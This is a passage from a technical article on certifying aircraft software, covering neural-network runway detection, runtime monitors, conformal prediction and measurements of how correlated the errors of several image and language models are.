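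The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, also behaved largely as its requirements specified. It could push the nose down based on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and stop acting when they disagree, as a fail-passive duplex system does. DO-178C starts from the requirements given to the software, so finding mistakes in them is mainly the task of the system's safety assessment.

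The more basic criticism is that completing a list of tasks doesn't establish a failure rate. A catastrophic failure must be rarer than one in a billion hours, and Level A is the process assigned to software that could cause one, but nobody has shown that Level A software achieves that rate. RTCA's DO-178C warns that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate and that analysts can't use it as one. An analyst building a fault tree may therefore have a failure rate for every gyroscope and power supply but not for the program that all the channels run.

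*Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (McDermid, 2001) questioned whether stricter processes had been shown to produce correspondingly safer software. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report for the US National Academies by Jackson, Thomas and Millett, argued that following a good process might be necessary but wasn't enough. Developers should also state explicitly what the software must do to be safe and provide direct evidence that it does.

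The best defence of the current approach is its record. Airliners have flown for decades with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, and accidents caused by code that failed to meet its requirements have been extremely rare. In *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) accepts that the method seems to work but notes that the reasons are not well understood. The record also comes from experienced companies that changed their designs cautiously, and it may depend on that experience and caution as much as on the 71 objectives, all of which a newcomer could meet without either.

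Littlewood and Rushby (2012) suggested one way to connect process evidence to a probability, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"*. A complex program almost certainly contains some fault, but a very simple monitor might contain none. Careful development and mathematical proof can support an estimate of the chance that it does. If the main channel fails on one landing in 100,000, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor has any fault at all, the chance that both fail on a given landing is at most:

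10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸

This multiplication doesn't require the two programs to fail independently, because a monitor with no faults works on every landing, including the difficult ones. The first number can come from testing, but the second remains an expert's judgement. To count as having no faults, the monitor must also have none in its requirements.

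## Making the case for a neural network that finds the runway

A program written by hand has requirements that somebody can check, even if they turn out to be wrong. A neural network that finds a runway in a camera image contains no code describing a runway. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the network's millions of numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on thousands of pictures. Nobody can tell by reading those weights what the network will do with a new picture.

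There are still good reasons to want such a system. Many runways have no ILS, and people can jam satellite signals. At Munich, the ILS beam led a 777 off the runway when the visibility was 2 km. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus and several partners, treats the camera as a source of position that doesn't need the ILS. But an ordinary camera sees no further through fog than a pilot does. It could guide a landing at a runway without a beam, or check the beam in clear air, but it can't replace the ILS in the weather for which engineers invented automatic landing.

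### From a picture to a position

Most designs have three stages, which Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, set out. One network draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the picture to that box. A second network marks features inside the crop, usually the runway's four corners. The last stage is ordinary geometry and involves no learning. It starts from the surveyed coordinates of the corners and searches for the aircraft position and attitude that would put them where the network marked them, by making this sum as small as possible:

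Σ (marked corner − calculated corner)²

Each runway corner gives two numbers, its horizontal and vertical coordinates in the image, so four corners give eight. The aircraft's position and attitude have three unknowns each, six in total, which leaves two spare numbers that a monitor can use.

How much a small marking error matters depends on the distance. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, a runway 150 ft wide spans about 7 pixels from 6,000 m away. An error of one pixel in that width changes the estimated distance by about 900 m if the system judges distance from width alone. At 280 m the runway spans 145 pixels, and the same error is worth about 2 m. (The runway's length helps too, so a real system should do better than this at long range.)

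The geometry also depends on accurate surveyed coordinates. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) started from an open worldwide database of runway corners and found that the entries were usually off by a few metres, and sometimes by more where an airport had repainted its markings. They had to correct the coordinates for every source of images they used. A wrong corner in an aircraft's database would shift the estimated position on every approach to that runway, however well the network worked, much as the outdated magnetic tables affected some Airbus aircraft.

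### Which parts of the argument carry over

The permitted risk doesn't depend on how the equipment works. A fault-free system that uses a network still has to keep short touchdowns to one in a million landings, and a fail-passive system may drop out on no more than one approach in 1,000.

Redundant hardware works as before, up to a point. Cameras and processors break at rates that engineers can estimate, and with three of each the earlier arithmetic for two faults in 17 seconds applies. But three cameras behind the same wet windscreen don't fail separately, and three copies of one network make the same mistake on the same picture. (Whether different networks would make different mistakes is a harder question.)

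The accuracy demonstration carries over in part. Engineers can still draw winds, weights and approach speeds from known distributions and simulate the landing, but the simulator also has to produce the pictures, including shadows, tyre marks and worn paint. They can validate a simulated flight path by laying it over a recorded one, but it is much less clear how closely a synthetic picture has to resemble a real one. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. It did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from four other sources.

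The old method can't establish the failure rate of the trained function. A radio altimeter fails because a part breaks, and there are records of how often such parts break. A network's weights don't wear out, and its failure rate is how often the aircraft encounters images that the network handles wrongly. Component data don't include that number. Development assurance doesn't supply it either, since nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, and full test coverage means very little when processing a single image runs nearly all of the network's code.

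The training images partly replace written requirements, and they can also be wrong. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of runway images that many researchers now use. Most are synthetic, and some are labelled footage of real landings. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared the collection's 12,212 training images with the approach paths and attitudes they had specified for the task. Only 64% fell within the specification, and they discarded the rest.

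### What the tests have measured

Researchers usually score a detector by overlap, the area shared by the drawn box and the true box divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size has a 50% overlap if it sits a third of its width to one side, and a 75% overlap if it is off by a seventh.

LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at 260 of the world's busiest airports. Bougacha and colleagues kept half the airports for testing, so none of the test runways appeared in the detector's training images. The detector's average precision was 0.967 at 50% overlap and 0.81 at 75% overlap. A score of 1 would mean it found every runway with no false detections.

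These are respectable scores, but every picture shows clear weather, and Bougacha and colleagues leave night and bad weather for later work. The pictures also stop 280 m before the threshold. On a three-degree path to a point 305 m past the threshold, the aircraft is then at a height of:

(280 + 305) × tan 3° ≈ 31 m, or about 100 ft

The FAA starts the exposure time for a fail-passive system at 100 ft, so the test leaves out all the seconds that count.

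Dario and colleagues trained a small detector on 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others, with a required overlap of 70%. Counting both missed runways and false boxes, it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. That error rate is about 200,000 times the one in a million permitted for a short landing.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because a wrong box in one picture isn't a failed landing. A camera might take 30 pictures a second, and the system can ignore an odd one. If each picture had a separate one in five chance of going wrong, the chance of ten bad ones in a row would be:

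0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

By that reckoning, a third of a second of pictures would close the gap. But low sun and worn paint last for the whole approach. If all the errors came from causes like these, one landing in five would go wrong and the gap would still be five powers of ten. The true failure rate is presumably somewhere in between, but both experiments scored each picture by itself, so their results are of little help in estimating it.

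The same doubt applies to the sample size. If a detector tends to get a whole runway right or wrong, Dario and colleagues had closer to 79 independent trials than to 2,212. Even a perfect score on 79 runways would rule out only failure rates above about 4%.

They also altered the test images to imitate bad conditions at three strengths, which raised the share of wrong images from 20% to the following:

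| Alteration | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24% | 26% | 29% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 39% | 41% |
| Excess brightness | 28% | 45% | 61% |
| Out of focus | 25% | 42% | 62% |
| Camera noise | 32% | 60% | 82% |

The fog here is a haze that software adds to a clear picture, and it does surprisingly little harm. The detector still got 71% of the severe cases right, so most of the runways must have remained visible. In real fog with an RVR of 1,000 ft, a runway 1,900 ft ahead might not appear in the picture. The figures for camera noise are more worrying, since a failing sensor could produce noise on a clear day.

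Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, report average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels in locating the runway corners, depending on the network. They split the LARD images at random between training and testing. Dario and colleagues avoided this because pictures of one runway are so alike that a random split leaks information from training into the test. The figures may therefore overstate the networks' accuracy at airports that were not in the training data.

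Knowing the average error also helps little in predicting rare large ones. Valentin and colleagues found that a normal distribution fitted their corner errors well. Klushyn and colleagues, working with everyday photographs, got a better fit from a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. In a hypothetical case where touchdown errors followed a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, about one landing in 780 would exceed a limit 4.75 standard deviations from the average, compared with one in a million under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

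### Guaranteed boxes and proofs

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution. The engineer runs the trained detector on a set of calibration images and measures how far each side of its box falls short of enclosing the runway. If the box may fail to enclose the runway in a fraction α of cases, each of the four sides gets a quarter of that allowance. The engineer then moves each side outward by the shortfall that only a fraction α/4 of the calibration images exceeded.

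Zouzou and colleagues needed this because their detectors almost never enclosed the whole runway, despite average precision of 97% or 98%, and a crop that cuts off corners spoils the next stage. They set α at 30%, so the boxes should enclose at least 70% of runways. Their best version moved each side out by about 9 pixels on average and enclosed 77%.

A 30% error rate is a long way from anything a landing system could use, and lowering α soon becomes expensive. With *n* calibration images, the method gives a finite margin only if:

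*n* ≥ 4/α − 1

For an α of 30%, 13 images are enough, but one in 1,000 takes about 4,000 and one in a million takes about four million. The method still needs enough data to observe a rare event. The guarantee also holds only if the new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images. It is an average over all the new images, so a detector could meet it while failing on most approaches into a low sun.

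Formal verification aims for proof instead of statistical evidence. A verifier can establish, for example, that no small change to a given image moves the network's output by more than a stated amount. Applying this to landing is difficult because, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) explain in *NNLander-VeriF*, nobody has a mathematical model connecting the aircraft's position to the image the camera will record. To fill this gap, they express the geometry of an idealised camera as a second network and join it to the first, so that a verifier can analyse both together. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) addresses verifying networks that mark keypoints, with a requirement that covers the points jointly.

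A proof of this kind is useful because it covers every position in a range, not just a sample. But it applies only to the modelled runway, which doesn't include snow, skid marks or a lorry on the threshold unless somebody has added them, so the proof can't give a failure rate for real approaches.

### Letting the network be wrong

A fail-passive design can use a network that gives more than one wrong answer in a billion, as long as a runtime monitor detects each wrong answer in time and the system can hand over control to a safe fallback.

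Suppose the network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, which would already use up the whole allowance for disconnects. Dangerous guidance that the monitor misses has to be extremely remote, taken here as one approach in ten million. If the monitor misses a fraction *m* of the network's mistakes:

1/1,000 × *m* = 1/10,000,000, so *m* = 1/10,000

Showing the first figure with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 approaches without a mistake. Showing the second takes about 30,000 realistic mistakes, all caught by the monitor. The main attraction of this route is that it avoids a direct test of the whole system, which would take 30 million approaches. The calculation doesn't assume that the monitor and network fail independently, because *m* is measured on the network's own mistakes, but it does assume that the mistakes in the test resemble those in service.

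The best monitor compares the network's position with one from another kind of sensor. A camera and a radio receiver fail for different reasons, since glare affects only the camera and a taxiing aircraft that bends the radio beam affects only the receiver. At Munich, three receivers picked up the same false signal, and a working camera system could have given a position that conflicted with theirs. As in any duplex system, though, the aircraft would need a third source, such as a satellite receiver, to determine which of the two was right.

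The less accurate sensor limits how small an error a comparison can catch. Suppose the camera's sideways error has a standard deviation of 3 ft and the satellite receiver's is 10 ft. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 10.4 ft, so a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations comes to 47 ft, while the aircraft's outer wheels in the earlier example had 50 ft to spare. If the receiver's standard deviation were also 3 ft, the threshold could come down to 19 ft.

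Inertial sensors record how the aircraft has moved since the last picture, so they can be used to check changes in the network's position. If that position jumps 50 ft sideways in a thirtieth of a second, the network is wrong. The check can't detect a 50 ft error that has been there since the start of the approach, because inertial sensors don't measure where the runway is.

The fallback must already be running and steering close to the same path, or the changeover will cause the sort of lurch that kept disconnecting the VC10's second autopilot. On an airliner, the fallback could also be the pilot, who is better placed to take over than in fog, because when a camera can pick out the runway, the pilot usually can too. That makes a fail-passive camera system fairly plausible, but it also limits the system's usefulness.

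### Checking the corners against each other

Valentin and colleagues built a monitor that needs no second sensor. Its method comes from satellite navigation, where a receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals agree. Once the geometry stage has found the best position and attitude, the monitor calculates where the corners should appear from there and compares the results with the marked corners. It divides each difference by the error the network predicted for that corner, allows for the six unknowns already fitted, and adds up the squares.

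If the predicted errors are accurate and nothing is wrong, this total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each spare number. The chance that it exceeds a threshold *x* is then e^(−*x*/2). For one false alarm in 1,000 pictures:

*x* = 2 ln 1,000 ≈ 13.8

Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing their network's predicted errors by about 20%. Without that correction, the same threshold would produce about eight false alarms in 1,000 pictures.

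To test the monitor, they shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m in every validation image. The totals for the altered images were clearly separate from those for the normal images. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one type of fault, and a large one. They also don't report a rate of misses or false alarms, so the result can't be compared with the one in 10,000.

The check also has a structural weakness. With eight measurements and six unknowns, on average only a quarter of the squared size of an error in a random direction appears as disagreement between the corners. The rest goes into the estimated position and attitude. Taking the attitude from inertial sensors leaves three unknowns and raises the share to five-eighths. More keypoints would help too, but one network marks them all from one picture, so their errors may well be correlated. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge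 that the monitor can't detect the fault if the errors are perfectly correlated.

This could happen at an airport with parallel runways. If the network marks the corners of the left runway when the aircraft should land on the right one, and the two are the same size, the corners will be perfectly consistent with each other, but the aircraft position calculated from them will be wrong. The situation is not unusual, since airports with two or more runways handle about 80% of commercial traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

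Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, go a step further and calculate how large an undetected error could be. The result is a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has slipped past the check. The system compares it with an alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate, and withdraws itself whenever the protection level is larger. To find the protection level, it looks for the smallest error *ℓ* for which the following total, added up over all the faults considered, stays within the permitted risk:

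Σ P(fault) × P(error exceeds *ℓ* and the check still passes, given the fault)

If any combination of corner errors is possible, no finite bound exists, because the check cannot detect some combinations. The designer therefore has to list the faults to consider and give each one a probability. For satellites, these probabilities can come from operators' long records of faults, but nobody can take a network's failure rate from component data. If the permitted risk is one in ten million and a bad corner occurs once in 1,000 pictures, the check is allowed to miss one bad corner in 10,000. If the designer instead assumes that a bad corner occurs once in 100,000 pictures, the check is allowed to miss one in 100, and the protection level shrinks even though the network has not improved.

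### Does the picture resemble the training data?

Another kind of monitor looks for signs that the network is operating outside the conditions it was designed and trained for. Dario and colleagues tested three such monitors. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the specified approach. The second measures the picture's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges, and rejects values that were rare in the training data. The third examines the network's internal values and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct detections.

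They report the results as shares of all images. Converting them into shares of the wrong and correct images makes the monitors easier to judge:

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach geometry | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Picture statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
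| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in the first two columns, and two of these monitors come close. Together, the monitors catch about half of the errors, but they also reject so many good images that the accepted ones are hardly more trustworthy than before. The combined monitors reject 41% of all images, about 400 times the one in 1,000 allowed for losing a fail-passive system. Another 10.5% of images are wrong and get through, a rate about a million times higher than one in ten million. These are also rates per image, not per landing. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

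The monitor of picture statistics caught 96% of the errors in severe artificial fog, but only by rejecting 95% of all the pictures. In mild fog, it rejected a slightly larger share of the pictures the network got right than of those it got wrong. An unfamiliar picture is therefore only a rough sign that the network's answer is wrong.

The monitors are still useful. A system approved only for clear weather should withdraw in fog, even if its answers are right, and engineers can verify a simple rule about approach geometry by conventional means. But the geometry monitor needs the aircraft's position from another source, such as a satellite receiver. Comparing that position directly with the network's estimate would be a much stronger test.

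### What the monitor has to guarantee

The safety argument now depends on the monitor, whatever it compares. It must catch enough of the network's mistakes and act before the aircraft has strayed far. Its own failures must not stay hidden, so it needs a self-test before the approach or a design like the VC10 comparator's, in which a broken part causes a disconnection. It must also accept good guidance on nearly every approach. A monitor made of ordinary code can go through the strictest development process, but one that learned its limits from the same pictures as the network brings back part of the original problem.

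If a runway has no beam and satellite signals are jammed, the aircraft has no independent position to check the camera against. The remaining checks can catch errors that scatter the corners, jump from one picture to the next or come with an odd-looking image, but they miss a steady, consistent error in an ordinary-looking picture. The system can then be safe only if a pilot is watching the runway and able to take over, or if it uses the camera only at heights where a late discovery still leaves room for a go-around. An aircraft with nobody on board able to fly has neither safeguard, although an emergency system might still be justified because it would rarely be used.

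### Where the rules stand

Regulators are still writing the rules for certifying neural networks like this. In 2021 a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published a statement of concerns about certifying AI. The committee concluded that existing standards aren't adequate for safety-critical systems that use AI, as Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

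The committee has since been drafting a standard for equipment that uses machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from that month list June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the end of 2026. A runway detector with fixed weights gives the same answer every time it gets the same picture, so the page's description of AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" is misleading for such a detector. The difficulty is predicting its answer for a picture on which it hasn't been tested.

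After a series of concept papers, EASA opened a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, for three months of consultation in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. These are the first two of EASA's three levels, and the third is for systems with more authority of their own. The proposal is generic, but Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second one, planned for 2026, to apply it to the rules of each part of aviation.

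EASA's three levels describe how much the machine does without a person, but a landing function also has to be classed by the harm it could cause. The concept papers anticipated limits on approving learned components at software levels A and B, which cover catastrophic and hazardous failures. Those limits would apply to a network that steered an airliner to the ground by itself. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets no such levels. It favours starting with lower-risk uses and treats systems whose training is finished differently from those that go on learning in service.

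The monitored design may offer a route to certification. Where two independent functions would both have to fail, ARP4754A also lets the developer apply the strictest process to one and a process as low as level C to the other. The developer could build a conventional monitor and fallback to level A and the network to level C, if the regulator accepted that they were independent. Neither agency appears to have certified any learned landing function.

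## Whether several learned models fail independently

A designer who wants to outvote a network's mistakes needs networks that differ, since identical copies err together. Suppose each of three networks gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be dangerously wrong on about three approaches in a million. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the failures of programs hand-written by students were far from independent. Networks' failures might be more independent, because engineers can vary the networks' design and training data, or less, because networks usually learn from much the same images.

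### What a correlation of 0.3 does

The correlation *r* between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. If each has an error rate of *p*, the chance that both are wrong is:

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *r* at 0.3, that comes to:

10⁻⁶ + 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴

This is about 300 times the figure for independent errors. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 30% of the time, instead of 0.1%. The *p*² term hardly matters, and *r* acts much like the beta factor in the earlier calculation, except that 30% of faults are shared instead of 1%.

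A vote of three fails if at least two models err. Each of the three pairs errs together 3 times in 10,000. If all three models err whenever two do, the vote fails 3 times in 10,000, and if all three never err together, it fails 9 times. The beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes that *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies to language models, gives about 6 failures in 10,000. A single network therefore fails between 1.1 and 3.3 times as often as the vote. If errors were independent, it would fail about 330 times as often.

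(This counts any two errors as a failure. Mid-value selection can survive two errors in opposite directions, so it also matters whether the models make the *same* mistake.)

Adding more programs to a vote doesn't necessarily help. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of inputs on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. In the earlier example, one input in 1,000 was difficult and each program had a one in ten chance of getting it wrong, so *r* is about 0.1. A vote of three cuts the failures from 10 in 100,000 inputs to 2.8, and a large enough committee would almost never fail. But if each program got the difficult input wrong nine times in ten, a vote of three would get it wrong 97% of the time, and adding programs would increase that rate.

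### Pictures that fool every classifier

The longest record of shared errors comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared 66 classifiers, or 2,145 pairs, on 50,000 of these photographs. Their average accuracy was 75.6%. If two classifiers with that accuracy made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 63% of photographs. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports an observed figure about 25 percentage points higher, which implies a correlation (*r*) of about 0.68 between their errors. Both classifiers were wrong on roughly 18% of photographs, compared with the 6% expected if their errors were independent.

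Using different architectures doesn't make models fail independently. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that image networks from different families, including a pair with 121 and 18 layers, were more consistent with each other in their errors than two people were. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that classifiers retrained with different sets of labels or different backbones (the part of a network that extracts features from the image) still resembled each other more than they resembled people.

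*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) shows how a vote could fail outright. It tested ten designs on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. In one run, all ten got the same 1,779 pixels wrong. On those pixels, 83% of their answers mistook one class for another, while the opposite mistake was rare. The affected pixels made up 17.6% of the test pixels in the class that the models failed to recognise, and adding a tenth design of the same general kind did not help on them.

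### Language models that are wrong together

Researchers have far more data on large language models, the networks behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

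One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them. The fact that two channels come from different suppliers is therefore weak evidence that the channels differ.

These figures describe what happens once both models have erred, and don't say how often they do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average *r* was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. The number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth is roughly:

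*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The number of effective votes can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6, however many models join the panel. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns should have reached about 94%. Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers, since a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But the number of effective votes was similar on three other sets of questions.

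A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that erred on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

How closely two models' errors match also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (0.74 for Claude and Gemini), against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far each model's responses deviated over 62 tasks. There, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, while a group of other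 models averaged 0.90. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do make it risky to apply a correlation measured on one task to another.

### Do stronger models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, more accurate models were more likely to share a wrong answer, even after allowing for a shared developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same result with a better measure. They started from error consistency, which equals *r* when two models are equally accurate, and changed it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the probability each model gave to each answer option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though they compared each model only with models from other developers.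 Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Programming gives the opposite result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models write programs for 224 contest problems and counted how often two programs failed the same tests. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Dividing their score by the square root of one less than the number of tests turns it into *r*. With ten ordinary tests per problem, the average is about 0.7. The least similar pair of models comes out at 0.27, and a pair of weaker models at 0.8. (They compared only programs that had already failed something, so these values aren't directly comparable with Kohli's.)

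Simple mistakes shared by models that are weak at programming may partly explain the difference. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none of them. Multiple-choice questions, by contrast, give every model the same tempting wrong answer. The measures also differ, because Nogueira and colleagues recorded which tests a program failed but not whether its wrong outputs matched another program's. Neither result establishes whether models that interpret camera images of a runway would fail independently.

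Better models can fail together less often even if their errors are more alike. If each model's error rate falls from 20% to 2% while *r* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the chance that both are wrong falls from 10.4% to 1.4%. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the better models, and adding the second model helps less than it did before.

### Making the models differ

The simplest method is to run one model several times with some randomness, but this barely helps. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models and found that a vote among three runs of the same model barely reduced its losses. Giving each run a different reasoning strategy didn't help in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which tested this on competition mathematics.

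Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the gain that independent errors would give was achieved by a vote among three programs. The share was 27% when one model wrote all three programs and 44% when different models wrote them. Varying the programming language raised the share from 37% to 44%, and varying the prompt raised it from 41% to 44%.

For image networks, changing the training seems to matter more. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared ImageNet models whose training differed by increasing amounts, from new random starting weights to different datasets, and found that their errors became less correlated as the training diverged. Engineers can also train networks with a reward for disagreeing. *Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) reports an error rate of 1.25% with this method on a simple two-class task, less than half that of the best single network. But the ordinary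 ensemble it used for comparison seems to have been a poor baseline, because it made about six times as many errors as the new ensemble and did much worse than its own best member.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared two approaches in a driving simulator. They either ran different detectors on one camera's picture or ran one detector on pictures from several cameras, spaced up to 60 cm to either side of the centre. The table gives the share of detections that every version got wrong, including missed and false objects:

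| Versions | Different detectors, one camera | One detector, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

If three detectors had each erred 19.4% of the time independently, all three would have been wrong together on about 0.7% of detections, a tenth of the observed figure. The two-version results imply an *r* of about 0.4 for different detectors and 0.75 for different cameras.

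A vote also doesn't recover everything that at least one version gets right. Majority voting among three detectors had an average precision of 0.560, while the best of the three scored 0.588 alone. Four detectors reached 0.609, but adding a fifth, weaker one lowered the score to 0.559. With three cameras, the vote scored 0.402, compared with 0.522 for the centre camera alone, partly because Nagao and Machida scored every camera on what the centre one could see.

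FCOS and SSD, the pair of detectors with the fewest shared errors, were both wrong on only 7.1% of detections, compared with about 15% for pairs from the YOLO family. But SSD is a weak detector, and accepting everything that either of them found gave an average precision of 0.551, lower than the 0.570 that FCOS achieved alone.

Several cameras are still a poor test of sensor diversity. Suppose a network errs on one approach in 1,000, and the designer can pair it either with a similar network or with an unrelated channel, such as a satellite receiver, that errs ten times as often:

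| Second channel | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network, error rate 1 in 1,000, *r* = 0.3 | 3 in 10,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Unrelated channel, error rate 1 in 100, *r* = 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 in 1,000 |

The less accurate channel cuts the joint errors by a factor of 30 but reduces availability. The extra disagreements would cause 11 disconnections in 1,000 approaches, 11 times the limit for a fail-passive system. An *r* of exactly zero is also optimistic, because if both channels use the same surveyed runway coordinates, a mistake in the survey affects both.

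*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) argues for voting among modules of different kinds, such as a neural network, a decision tree and a set of written rules. The rules are the most promising, since a decision tree trained on the same examples as the network may fail in the same cases.

### What imperfect diversity is worth

A second network with an *r* of 0.3 disagrees with the first on about 70% of the first one's mistakes, so a comparison monitor could catch that share of them if the errors are large enough to exceed its threshold. Few of the monitors tested on runway pictures did as well without rejecting a large share of good pictures. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, voting among five models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which removed a quarter of the failures.

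The voting rule can add to this. Li and Hai set the number of votes needed for approval according to how serious each kind of mistake is, and reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Over four-fifths of that reduction came from accounting for the seriousness of mistakes, and the rest from modelling the correlations. A landing system that continues only if every channel agrees is an extreme case of such a rule. *Hidden Clones* (2026) suggests counting each family of models as one vote, so that near-copies can't outvote the others.

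The money might still be better spent on one good model. The best pair in Nogueira and colleagues' study had a reliability of 0.97, while the stronger model in that pair scored 0.98 alone. But a single model's output can't be checked against a second one when it is wrong, and for a fail-passive system, comparing outputs to detect errors may be more useful than combining them by vote.

### Why it can't support one in ten million

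Suppose three networks each err on only one approach in 100,000, far better than any runway detector discussed here. *r* must be below 0.01 for a vote to fail no more than once in ten million approaches, and below about 0.003 if all three rarely err together. The least similar pair of judges in Kohli's panel had an *r* of 0.16. At that value, two networks would err together on 1.6 approaches in a million, which is 16 times the limit for the vote.

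Nobody has measured *r* for errors this rare. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, and *r* may be lower among rare errors, which would strengthen the case for voting. Li and Hai's analysis gives one way to estimate how much lower. They assume that each model has a hidden score for each case, part of which all the models share, and that a model errs when its score crosses a cutoff. The scores of models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. That correlation gives an *r* of 0.39 at an error rate of 30%, the same as Kohli measured, but only 0.09 at an error rate of one in 1,000.

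That would make joint errors about 95 times as common as independence predicts, instead of 300. Li and Hai also have a formula for the error that remains however many models vote. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ the correlation between the hidden scores, a model with an error rate of *p* leaves:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ)

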